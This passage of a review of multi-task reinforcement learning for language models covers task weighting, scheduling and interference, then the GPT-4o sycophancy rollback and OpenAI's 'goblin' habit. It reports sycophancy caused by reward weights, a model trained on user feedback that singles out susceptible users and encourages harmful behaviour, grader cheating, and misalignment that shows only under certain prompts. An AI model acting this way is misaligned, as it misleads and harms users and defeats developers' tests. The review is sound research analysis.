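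| A | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.13 | Falls |
| B | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.11 | Falls slightly |
| C | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.06 | Rises |

Tasks B and C have the same reward, so a method based only on rewards would raise their weights equally. Here the extra training goes to C, which has stopped improving.

The ratio-preserving sampler carries out the first step by setting a target number of useful prompts for each task, discarding prompts whose responses all earn the same reward, and sampling until it reaches the targets or a fixed limit. To save time, it multiplies each task's sampling weight by 1/(1 − ρ), up to a cap, where ρ is the estimated share of that task's prompts that will be discarded. In the earlier example with tasks A and B, the multipliers are 5 and 1.25, so it samples A four times as often as B.

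### What the sampler and the weights contribute

The researchers trained a model with 3 billion parameters on Countdown, Zebra logic puzzles, and ARC, in which the model infers a rule from examples. They compared the full method with standard GRPO, with each of the method's two parts alone, and with DAPO, a version of GRPO that discards prompts that produce no gradient but doesn't control the mix of tasks among the remaining prompts.

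| Training method | Accuracy on the worst task |
|---|---|
| Standard GRPO | 30.3% |
| Adaptive weights without the sampler | 41.9% |
| DAPO | 52.6% |
| Sampler with equal, fixed weights | 54.6% |
| Multi-Task GRPO | 58.8% |

Here, the full method beat standard GRPO by about 28 percentage points and DAPO by 6. With nine tasks, it beat them by 16 and 6 points. In another test, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with the full method on mathematics, ARC and science questions scored 37.6% on its worst task, compared with 25.0% for DAPO and 15.0% for standard GRPO.

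Most of the gain over standard GRPO in the three-task test seems to come from replacing prompts that produce no gradient, since DAPO also replaces them and achieves most of the gain. Changing the task weights without the sampler lowered average accuracy from 52.0% to 43.9%. The algorithm gave ARC an average weight of about 80%, but ARC made up only about 45% of the prompts left after filtering. With the sampler and equal weights, average accuracy was 68.9%, compared with 65.2% for DAPO.

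The sampler makes each training step about 10% slower than with DAPO. The full method still reached 50% accuracy on the worst task in 39 hours, whereas DAPO took 98. But the sampler only controls the number of useful prompts. If programming prompts have larger gradients than mathematics prompts, as Wu and colleagues found, programming still has a larger effective weight when the numbers of prompts are equal.

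### Adaptive sampling in robot control

Corrado and colleagues prevent the weights from collapsing in a different way. Their method samples tasks according to the gap between the agent's score and its target, with probabilities that tend towards:

probability of task i ∝ e^(η × gapᵢ)

The number η sets how strongly the method favours tasks with large gaps. With two tasks whose gaps are 0.8 and 0.2, the first gets about 77% of the practice if η is 2 and over 99% if η is 10. A penalty for departing from equal shares keeps η moderate, and every task has a minimum probability.

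The experiments used simulated robots and small grid worlds. On a set of six robots, the method was the only one that learned to control both a four-legged robot and a humanoid. It gave the four-legged robot 40% to 70% of the practice early in training. The other methods gave it around 30% for most of training, and the robot made no progress. Another method practised the hardest tasks first and dropped each one once it was solved. It did badly on several tasks because the agent's performance on them collapsed after the switch, and it had to learn them again.

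Sampling hard tasks more often also worked better than sampling all tasks equally and giving the hard ones more weight. Extra weight on the same few attempts doesn't give the agent new experience.

Both methods give extra practice to tasks on which the model does poorly, and both could waste it on a task the model cannot learn. The gap on such a task never closes and its score never improves. Impossible mazes attracted an adversary looking for low scores in a similar way. *Multi-Task GRPO* has a partial safeguard, since its sampler stops searching for useful prompts after a fixed number of tries.

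### When updates alternate between tasks

The way tasks are arranged across updates can make training unstable even when their proportions stay constant over the whole run. Zhang and colleagues compared two schedules for training an agent with 27 billion parameters on four kinds of task, which were code repair, terminal work, building software features, and office work such as handling email and calendars. Each update used 32 tasks, with eight attempts at each. In one schedule, all 32 tasks were of a single kind, and the kind rotated from one update to the next. In the other, every update contained eight tasks of each kind. Both schedules therefore used the same mixture over four updates.

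With alternating updates, the agent's entropy, which measures how random its choice of tokens is, peaked at step 16 and then dropped sharply. At step 25, the agent's reward on office tasks fell to zero as its attempts to use tools failed. With mixed updates, the reward stayed stable.

The researchers tentatively attribute this result to a delay. To save time, one copy of the model attempts tasks while another learns from the results, so the attempts come from a slightly outdated model. Under the alternating schedule, three updates on other tasks come between office updates. These can change how the model uses tools, so the next office update relies on attempts by a model that behaved differently. Every mixed update includes office tasks, which may counteract the drift.

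The researchers didn't test this explanation separately, and mixing tasks isn't a complete safeguard. In an earlier stage of training on three kinds of task together, reward on the office tasks collapsed repeatedly, partly because a lenient grader barely penalised invalid use of tools. Training became stable after they made the checks stricter, shortened the attempts and gave zero reward for malformed tool requests.

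Joint training can also become unstable because some tasks are easier than others. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Pacing Policy Optimization for Multi-Task Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small model on five agent tasks, including web shopping and database queries. The model soon settled into nearly fixed behaviour on some tasks while it was still trying different approaches on others. Late in training, its behaviour on the settled tasks suddenly became more random, apparently because of the updates for the unsettled ones.

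Their remedy gives each task its own limit in step 5 of GRPO. With a standard limit of 20%, a task's limit can rise to 28% if it needs more exploration or fall to 12% if it has settled too early. The limit tightens further when the task's entropy rises. This reduced the late disturbances and raised the average success rate.

### Evidence that tasks can coexist

Interference between tasks is far from universal. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics, science, logic and programming. They compared supervised training with reinforcement learning. They also compared training on the tasks together with training on them one after another. The percentages below are average changes relative to the starting model's accuracy.

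| Training method | Tasks mixed | Tasks in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training | +7.4% | −23.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | +12.6% | +24.9% |

Supervised training on one task after another reduced performance on the earlier tasks, while reinforcement learning in sequence improved performance on all four. Zhu and colleagues suggest that unequal gradients may explain why mixed reinforcement learning improved performance less than sequential reinforcement learning, but they didn't test this. The difference was smaller when they trained all the parameters instead of a small added set. Mixed training then raised average accuracy by 8.9 percentage points and sequential training by 10.2.

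They also trained separate copies of the model on each task and compared how the parameters had changed. The changes from reinforcement learning were over a hundred times smaller than those from supervised training and almost exactly at right angles to one another.

Part of their explanation follows from how GRPO calculates advantages. Let Sₖ be the gradient of the log-probability of response k, and let S̄ be the average of these gradients over the group. Advantages in a group add up to zero, so subtracting S̄ from every Sₖ makes no difference:

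(1/G) × Σ AₖSₖ = (1/G) × Σ Aₖ(Sₖ − S̄)

The parts that all the responses' gradients share cancel out, leaving only their differences. These differences are small when the responses come from the same model, which limits how much an update for one task can interfere with another. Supervised training has no such cancellation, and its example answers may be very different from what the model would have written. *Enough is as good as a feast* (2026) also concludes that reinforcement learning causes less conflict than supervised training. It attributes this to the algorithm itself, to training on the model's own responses, and to learning from bad responses as well as good ones.

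Training on one task can still improve another when the parameter changes for the two tasks are at right angles. In Zhu and colleagues' results, reinforcement learning on mathematics alone raised science accuracy by 7.6 percentage points. The right angles are therefore weak evidence that a model keeps its tasks as separate skills with no shared weighting.

Training on one task sometimes improves performance on another. *To Mix or To Merge* found that a model trained only on mathematics scored 58.5% on a set of difficult science questions, compared with 53.8% for a model trained only on science. A model trained on all five of the paper's domains scored 81.2% on one mathematics competition, compared with 77.7% for the mathematics specialist, but was slightly worse at programming than the programming specialist. Mixed training took 58.3% of the computing time needed to train five specialists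 and combine them into one model.

Zhang and colleagues found a similar benefit for office tasks. At its best, an agent trained on office work and two other kinds of task succeeded on 80.3% of a set of office tasks, compared with 76.5% for an agent trained only on office work. Both agents trained on the same number of office tasks, so the mixed agent had more training overall.

### Why the order of tasks matters

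The order in which a model learns tasks can affect whether they help or hurt each other. In *OMNI-THINKER*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 7 billion parameters on four tasks and measured how training on each one affected the others. They scored writing by how often a judge preferred the model's answer to one from GPT-4, an older OpenAI model.

| Reinforcement learning on | Mathematics | General questions | Programming | Writing |
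|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (starting model) | 55.5% | 41.5% | 29.6% | 74.2% |
| Mathematics only | 56.9% | 37.9% | 29.9% | 74.2% |
| General questions only | 55.1% | 51.3% | 30.5% | 63.0% |
| Programming only | 55.1% | 40.1% | 36.1% | 71.6% |
| Writing only | 56.0% | 42.0% | 30.1% | 78.3% |
| All four, mixed | 54.8% | 48.8% | 32.1% | 83.0% |
| All four, best predicted order | 60.4% | 52.2% | 35.4% | 84.2% |

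Training on general questions made the model much worse at writing, but training on writing didn't make it worse at general questions, so it makes sense to train on writing last. Li and colleagues used measurements like these to predict the best order without trying every one. Their method puts the tasks that other training most easily damages near the end. It chose programming, mathematics, general questions and then writing. The resulting model's average score was 6.2% higher than with mixed training and 12.4% higher than with merging four specialist models.

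One way tasks affect each other, even when they share no subject matter, is by changing how randomly the model chooses its words. Training on mathematics or programming made its word choice less random on every task, while training on writing made it more random. To test whether this mattered, Li and colleagues changed the temperature during training, a setting that controls this randomness. Raising the temperature while training on general questions reduced accuracy on them from 51.4% to 13.9%. Lowering it while training on writing raised the writing score from 78.3% to 82.5%, close to the score from mixed training.

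Training on tasks in sequence isn't always better than training on them jointly. In the nine-task experiment in *Multi-Task GRPO*, the best sequential run reached 41.1% on the worst task, roughly level with joint training by DAPO and below the full method's 46.3%. Accuracy on earlier tasks fell once training moved on, and the size of the drop depended on the task order. Unlike these sequences, the schedule that failed in *MACO-RL* switched tasks at every update and learned from outdated attempts.

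### Changed proportions at deployment

None of these studies tested how models perform when the proportions of tasks change in deployment. Wu, Zhang, Hu, Zhu, Li and their colleagues measured performance on each task and usually reported a plain average, as did *Multi-Task GRPO* and *To Mix or To Merge*. Corrado and colleagues did the same with robots.

As with policies X and Y, though, the separate task scores are enough to calculate the average after a pure mixture shift. In Wu and colleagues' largest model, sampling by gradient size raised programming accuracy from 49.2% to 50.7% but lowered average accuracy on the other three tasks from 66.2% to 63.7%. Overall accuracy was therefore lower with the four tasks in equal proportions. Assuming these scores are accurate, it would be higher if programming made up more than about 62% of requests and the other tasks shared the rest equally.

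This calculation isn't possible for a coverage gap. *Multi-Task GRPO* aims for robustness only within its training mixture and leaves other tasks to future work. Zhu and colleagues found some encouraging evidence that reinforcement learning on one task can help with others. It raised accuracy on the three omitted tasks by an average of 2.3 percentage points, while supervised training lowered it by 5.1 points. However, all four tasks had answers that a program could check.

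*To Mix or To Merge* found that a model trained on five domains at once became worse at judging whether its own reasoning and answers were correct, an ability the training hadn't rewarded. Its average score on this test fell from 83.3 before reinforcement learning to 58.1 after it, while the five specialists scored between 77.0 and 91.1. Its score for judging whether it had followed instructions fell from 72.3 to 27.5, although it had become much better at following them. A developer who looked only at the task scores would have missed this decline. The mixed run lasted 1,000 steps and each specialist's run lasted 400, so longer training, rather than the mixture, may have caused some of the loss.

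## The GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT flatter its users

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic, meaning that it tended to agree with users or praise them even when accuracy or good judgement called for something else. OpenAI had scored each answer with several reward signals, so it had to decide how much each signal should count.

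### The update and the rollback

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on 24 April and finished the next day. The new model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. When one user jokingly proposed opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes this exchange. It is a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

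Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday 28 April it began restoring an earlier version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

The restored version, from late March, was also sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept it because going back further would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding. The new reward signal based on users' ratings was added in the April update, so it can't explain the March version's sycophancy. Ratings may still have played some part earlier, because *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the incident, describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback as a normal part of how the company teaches its models.

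### How a change of weights can reverse a choice

OpenAI tests many small changes separately and then combines them into one update. During reinforcement learning, it scores each response with several reward signals, such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer.

The April update changed how training used user feedback, newer data and ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update also added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably made the sycophancy worse because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

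An invented example, similar to the earlier one about accuracy and politeness, shows how this could happen. Two answers to the same question each get one score from the main signal and another from user ratings.

| Answer | Main signal | User ratings | Total with weights 0.8 and 0.2 | Total with weights 0.6 and 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.68 |

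The frank answer scores 0.2 higher than the flattering one on the main signal but 0.5 lower on ratings. The flattering answer gets the higher combined score once ratings have more than 0.2/0.7, or about 29%, of the weight. A signal's effective weight depends on both the weight set in the training code and how much the signal's scores differ between answers.

Changes that are harmless separately can also cause harm together. Suppose the main signal has a weight of 0.8 and ratings have a weight of 0.2, and two changes each move 0.06 from the main signal to ratings. With either change alone, the frank answer still scores higher, 0.67 to 0.65. With both, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.66 to 0.64, which a developer who tested each change separately would have missed.

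Nobody outside OpenAI can check whether this is what happened, because the company published neither the model's weights nor any ablations, which are comparison runs that leave out one change at a time.

### How training enlarges a small lead

A lead of 0.08 sounds minor, but training can turn it into a large difference in behaviour. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealised form of training that maximises reward while penalising the model for moving too far from its starting point. The result is:

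new probability of a response ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

The number β measures how strongly training pushes the model towards high rewards. In the invented example, the model starts out giving the flattering answer 20% of the time and the frank one 80%.

| Training pressure β | Flattering answers with weights 0.8 and 0.2 | Flattering answers with weights 0.6 and 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
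| 10 | 12% | 36% |
| 50 | 1% | 93% |

Shapira and colleagues prove that sycophancy rises on a prompt with many possible answers exactly when the average of e^(β × reward) is higher for agreeing answers than for correcting ones. If β is small, this amounts to comparing average rewards, but if β is large, a few agreeing answers with extremely high rewards can be enough to make sycophancy rise. This doesn't happen to a model that never agrees with a false belief, because training has no agreeing answers to make more likely.

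They also tested public reward models, which are trained to predict human preferences. The prompts were factual questions where the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's reply. For each prompt, the researchers collected 64 answers that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. The reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score than the corrections on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts.

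The researchers then sampled several answers to each prompt from a model and kept the one with the highest reward. Sampling more answers made the model more sycophantic on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and less sycophantic on the others. The same reward model can therefore increase or reduce sycophancy, depending on what people ask.

User ratings may be an especially risky training signal. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy will be worse if the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, since a rater with a mistaken belief may prefer an answer that shares it. They haven't tested this, but ChatGPT's thumbs-up ratings come from the people who wrote the prompts. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality than other answers and trusted the sycophantic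 model more.

### A public experiment with reward weights

The closest public equivalent to the missing ablations comes from Meta. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares three versions of a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Their training differed only in the weight on a reward that predicted whether users would give a response a heart-shaped "Love" reaction. The weights on helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3.

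| Weight on Love | Helpfulness as a share of all weights | Love reactions from users | Helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | 64% | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 54% | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The helpfulness weight stayed the same, but its share of the total fell as the Love weight rose, much as OpenAI says its own main signal weakened. The models became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. They also said goodbye more often, because users tend to give hearts at the end of a conversation. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart. The version with the highest Love weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was typing gibberish.

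Han and colleagues' results are strong evidence that reward weights shape a model's manner, and they make OpenAI's explanation more credible. They don't directly replicate what happened with GPT-4o, because the study measured tone rather than agreement with false beliefs. It also gave each reward its own set of prompts, whereas OpenAI describes rating each response with several signals.

Neither case shows that a model has an internal weighting of rewards, because a model with a simple habit of being cheerful would behave much like one that weighed approval against accuracy. An earlier experiment counts against the simplest version of internal reward aggregation, in which the model gives honesty and approval the same relative weight with every user. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a model trained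 on ratings from simulated users who were seeking therapy-like support. Even when only 2% of the users would reward encouragement of harmful behaviour, the model learned to recognise them from details about them and encouraged that behaviour, while giving the other users appropriate advice. A model with one fixed weighting could still do this if it first predicted how each user would react.

### The growth of personal advice

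People were also asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, according to OpenAI, which said this use hadn't been a primary focus.

Usage data are consistent with this account but don't confirm it. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) found that messages unrelated to work had grown from 53% to more than 70% of messages, and that practical guidance was one of the three most common topics. But they also found that self-expression made up a relatively small share, and OpenAI's summary of the findings put "expressing", which includes personal reflection and play, at 11% of messages. None of these categories counts deeply personal advice separately.

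A model that hasn't changed can still become more sycophantic on average if a larger share of its users' questions are personal. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found sycophancy in 9% of conversations where people asked Claude what to do in their own lives. The rate was 25% for relationships, which made up 12% of these conversations, so it must have been about 7% for the other topics combined. If relationships grew to 30% of the conversations and both rates stayed the same, the overall rate would rise to about 12%.

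The growth of personal advice can't explain the sudden change in April, because users complained as soon as the update came out and their habits hadn't changed overnight. OpenAI had retrained the model, so the incident is much weaker evidence about mixture shifts than about reward weights. The growth of personal advice better explains why sycophancy could do more harm and why OpenAI wasn't looking for it.

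A change in how people used ChatGPT could also have affected the training, because the ratings came from users. In Meta's data, Love reactions clustered in areas such as companionship and personal writing. If thumbs-up ratings follow a similar pattern, more personal conversations would mean more ratings that reward warmth and validation. OpenAI hasn't reported whether this happened.

Anthropic later trained its models on invented relationship conversations that imitated the ways users push back against advice. When tested on continuing real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6. It also improved on other personal topics, which suggests that sycophancy is linked across topics. But much else changed between the two models, so Anthropic can't attribute the improvement to this training.

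### Why the tests missed the problem

OpenAI's offline tests, which use fixed sets of prompts, covered areas such as mathematics, coding and chat performance. None of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly checked for harm by malicious users, but the April model could harm people who had asked for help in good faith.

OpenAI also ran A/B tests, which compare results from groups of users given different versions of a model. Users preferred the new version and, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, were more likely to return to it daily. But these tests relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, which the model had just been trained to earn, so they were unlikely to reveal that the ratings were a poor guide. Similarly, the Meta model trained with the most weight on Love reactions got the most of them from users, despite its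 16% drop in helpfulness.

Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI says its hands-on testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss that problem. By both accounts, OpenAI went ahead with the update because the results from users were good.

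A standard sycophancy test might not have caught the flattery either. The models that Williams and colleagues trained to exploit susceptible users often scored no worse on such tests after that training than before it.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception or personality flaws as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let volunteers try some models early.

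For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI scored responses for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal in training. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the sycophancy score on a fixed set of conversations fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. In early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying ones. GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many other ways, so the new reward signal may not account for the whole drop.

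Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest penalty on agreeing answers that stops training from increasing sycophancy. In the invented example with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, this penalty is 0.08, which is the flattering answer's lead in reward. Subtracting it from that answer's reward would keep flattery at 20%, however strongly the model was optimized. In practice, a developer needs a reliable way to detect agreement with a false belief, and the model may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

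OpenAI has also begun testing new models on the kinds of conversation users actually have. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) explains that the company takes recent conversations, removes the old model's last reply and has the new model write its own. The method works well for more common problems, but it can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than about one in 200,000 messages. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues looked at 13 cases where the rate of some unwanted behaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after a release. The simulation predicted the direction of change in 12 of them, while tests built from deliberately difficult prompts predicted it in 7.

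They also measured how a change in conversations affects a frozen model's behaviour. They had GPT-5.4 reply to conversations from its own deployment and from GPT-5.2's, and kept everything else the same. Across 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour, the change in conversations alone would have put their predictions off by a factor of at most about 2.5. The largest actual error was a factor of 21, mostly because the simulation differed from the real system.

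## How a reward for one ChatGPT personality spread to the others

OpenAI's trouble with GPT-4o came from rewards that applied to everyone's conversations. A year later, the company traced a much smaller oddity, a habit of mentioning goblins, to a reward it had applied under only one system prompt (OpenAI, *Where the goblins came from*, 2026).

ChatGPT users could choose a personality, which changed the model's system prompt. The prompt for the "Nerdy" personality described an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor" and included an instruction to undercut pretension with playful language. The parts of the prompt that OpenAI has published don't mention goblins.

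### How OpenAI traced the habit

After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that it was overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked to add those words to the check. Since the launch, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI didn't find this alarming at the time.

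Mentions of the creatures became even more common with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI looked at which users were getting them. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT. If the model had picked up an internet trend, the mentions would probably have been spread more evenly.

A prompt that asks for playfulness might lead a model to mention goblins even if training hadn't rewarded it for doing so, so OpenAI also examined the rewards. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers to the same task that did and didn't contain "goblin" or "gremlin". The reward for the Nerdy personality stood out because it gave higher scores to the answers with those words in 76.2% of the audited datasets. OpenAI didn't publish the size of the advantage, but even a small one can matter.

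Mentions of goblins were also easy to count with a word search, whereas bad advice has no single word that identifies it. Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the audit, because the training data are private. For models with open data, *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) introduces a tool that matches odd behaviour to patterns in the training examples. The tool traced many failures in the open model Tülu 3 to features of the data that happened to occur alongside a behaviour.

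### The same relative increase

The Nerdy reward explained the goblin mentions under the Nerdy prompt, but not the third of mentions that appeared elsewhere. OpenAI therefore tracked mentions during training with and without the prompt. The reward applied only when the prompt was present, yet mentions without the prompt rose by nearly the same relative proportion.

That is different from rising by the same amount. Here is an invented example with 2 million responses, of which 50,000 (2.5%) use the Nerdy prompt, and at most one goblin per response:

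| Responses | Goblin rate before | Goblin rate after | Relative increase | Absolute increase | Mentions before | Mentions after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nerdy | 3.9% | 7.8% | 100% | 3.9 points | 1,950 | 3,900 |
| All others | 0.05% | 0.10% | 100% | 0.05 points | 975 | 1,950 |

A third of the additional mentions came from responses without the Nerdy prompt, because those responses are 39 times as numerous. The absolute increase in mentions per response was much smaller for them, which can make the habit seem confined to the Nerdy prompt. Nerdy responses accounted for two-thirds of all mentions both before and after the increase, so that share alone couldn't have shown that the habit was spreading.

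Rates this low are hard to notice from outside OpenAI. *goblin mode 24 hours later* (2026), an informal test that predates OpenAI's explanation, asked five models ten times each what they would want to discuss about fantasy and adventure. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 each mentioned goblins once, and the three later models never did. The author took the results as evidence against the theory that training on human feedback had caused the habit. But at the invented rate of 0.10%, ten responses would contain no goblins 99% of the time.

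The parallel rise would occur if training had made the word more likely in general and the Nerdy prompt multiplied that likelihood. It would also occur if some other part of training had favoured goblins under every prompt. A second training run without the Nerdy reward could distinguish between these explanations, but OpenAI reported no such run. Its conclusion that the habit transferred is plausible, and the audit of the rewards supports it, but this evidence is less direct than an experiment.

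### From model outputs to later training data

OpenAI also describes a feedback loop that could carry the habit from one stage of training to the next:

1. Reinforcement learning rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the high-scoring answers contain a creature word.
3. The model uses the word more often in its later attempts.
4. OpenAI includes some of the model's outputs among its examples for supervised training.
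5. A model that trains on those examples learns to use the word even more.

Supervised training makes every word of an example more likely, including words that didn't make the example good, such as "goblin" in an otherwise excellent answer. When OpenAI searched the supervised training data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as verbal tics, but found that most uses of "frog" were relevant.

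OpenAI hasn't reported how much of the spread came from this loop and how much had already happened during reinforcement learning. It also hasn't said whether the reused answers kept the Nerdy prompt. If they didn't, supervised training would have taught the model to mention goblins under its ordinary prompt directly, rather than through transfer from the Nerdy prompt.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and creature words became less common in GPT-5.4's responses. This was close to a pure mixture shift, because one kind of conversation disappeared while the model, as far as is known, stayed the same. Based on the shares OpenAI published, goblin mentions should fall by about two-thirds if former Nerdy users saw them as rarely as everyone else.

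GPT-5.5 launched without the Nerdy personality, but it used creature words more than GPT-5.4 had. Its training had begun before OpenAI found the cause. Removing the personality from the product had removed the conversations where mentions of goblins were most common, but it had not undone what the model had learned from the reward and the reused examples.

For later training, OpenAI removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered out examples with creature words. It made both changes together, so a decline in creature words in later models wouldn't show which change caused it. For GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI added an instruction not to mention such creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". According to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* (2026), the instruction appeared twice in the prompt and became public when OpenAI posted part of Codex's code online.

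There is little public evidence on how well the fix worked. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed research and user reports up to 1 October 2026 and found few comparable measurements of the newest models.

### Whether trained behaviour stays with its prompt

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) have since reproduced the goblin habit in small open models, where they could control the training. They gave a model the opening line of the Nerdy prompt, added an instruction to always include a goblin, and had it answer ordinary requests. They then used supervised training to teach these answers to other copies of a model, each time with a different system prompt before the examples. They trained 120 versions, one for each combination of two models, four behaviours and 15 prompts, and tested each under prompts it hadn't trained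 with.

Whether the goblins spread depended heavily on the model's earlier training:

| Goblin training | Goblin rate under the persona prompt | Goblin rate under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| With a persona prompt only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| With no system prompt only | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| With no system prompt, then with a persona prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |

Training a model to mention goblins under a persona prompt led to almost no goblin mentions under other prompts. But when the model had first been trained to mention goblins with no system prompt, the same persona training raised the rate under other prompts by more than 20 percentage points. Something similar may have happened at OpenAI, since goblin mentions were already becoming more common by GPT-5.1, but nobody has tested this on OpenAI's models.

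Training with the opening line of the Nerdy prompt also kept mentions of goblins mostly to that prompt, with a gap of 61.9 points between it and the others. This result conflicts with OpenAI's account less than it seems to. In the first row of the table, goblins are about 160 times as common under the persona prompt as elsewhere, compared with 78 times in ChatGPT. A rate of 0.4% could still be a large relative increase for a model that had almost never mentioned goblins before.

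Zhao and colleagues attribute the differences to how close each prompt is to the model's default persona, the helpful assistant it plays when it has no system prompt. They measured closeness by comparing the network's internal activity under each prompt with its activity under the default, before training. The further a prompt was from the default, the more the behaviour tended to stay confined to that prompt. The correlation averaged 0.72 in one model and 0.59 in the other. Training with "You are a helpful assistant", which is close to the default, made mentions of goblins spread widely. One model mentioned them in 56.0% of answers under that prompt and 39.4% under others.

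The researchers reduced this leakage by penalising changes to the model's answers when it had no system prompt. The rate under other prompts fell from 39.4% to 4.5%, while the rate under the training prompt rose slightly to 61.0%.

All of these goblin experiments used supervised training, whereas the Nerdy reward was applied through reinforcement learning. Zhao and colleagues also used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, to train a model on programming problems with a grader that it could fool. The model cheated in 49.8% of its answers under the training prompt, which described an expert programmer. It cheated in 41.8% with no system prompt and in 53.6% with instructions not to cheat. Behaviour learned by reinforcement learning can therefore spread almost completely from one prompt to others, at least when the task stays the same.

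### Behaviour the prompt asks for

Whether a trained behaviour spreads also depends on whether the training prompt already produces it. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained GPT-4.1 on answers to mathematics questions that were all in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompt said "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English without that prompt, though it still often used capitals. They think this happened because the prompt already produced Spanish, so there was little pressure for training to change the model more generally, while the model had to learn the capitals from the training itself and so used them generally.

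This may help to explain why the goblins spread. The Nerdy prompt asked for playful language, so playfulness should have stayed mostly in responses given under that prompt, but the published parts of the prompt gave no reason to mention goblins. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (Riché and Warncke, 2026) reports that putting a fixed but irrelevant prompt in front of every training example can also confine a behaviour to that prompt. This complicates the explanation, because some of the confinement in such experiments may come from the model treating the prompt as a cue, whatever its content.

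When a harmful behaviour is confined to certain contexts, developers' tests can miss it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained models on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversation, then asked them questions unrelated to code. With no system prompt, less than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers and less than 2.1% of GPT-4.1's were harmful or hostile. When a system prompt asked for answers in a code-like format, the rates were 22.3% and 31.2%. A developer who tested the models only in the ordinary chat setting would have thought that the helpful conversations had offset the effect of the insecure code.

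How far a habit spreads also depends on the habit. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five language models to be unsafe or sycophantic on one topic, such as medicine, and tested them on others. Sycophancy spread almost fully to new topics, while unsafe advice usually spread less. For 14 pairs of topics, the rate of the behavior on the training topic closely predicted its rate on the other topic. After a mathematical transformation that stretches out very high and very low rates, a straight line accounted for at least 90% of the variation in the transformed rates.

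These results resemble OpenAI's finding that goblin mentions rose in tandem with the Nerdy prompt and without it, though Mukherjee and colleagues varied the topic rather than the system prompt. The results also mean that how far the goblin mentions spread doesn't reliably predict how far a more harmful habit would spread.

### Small shares with wide effects

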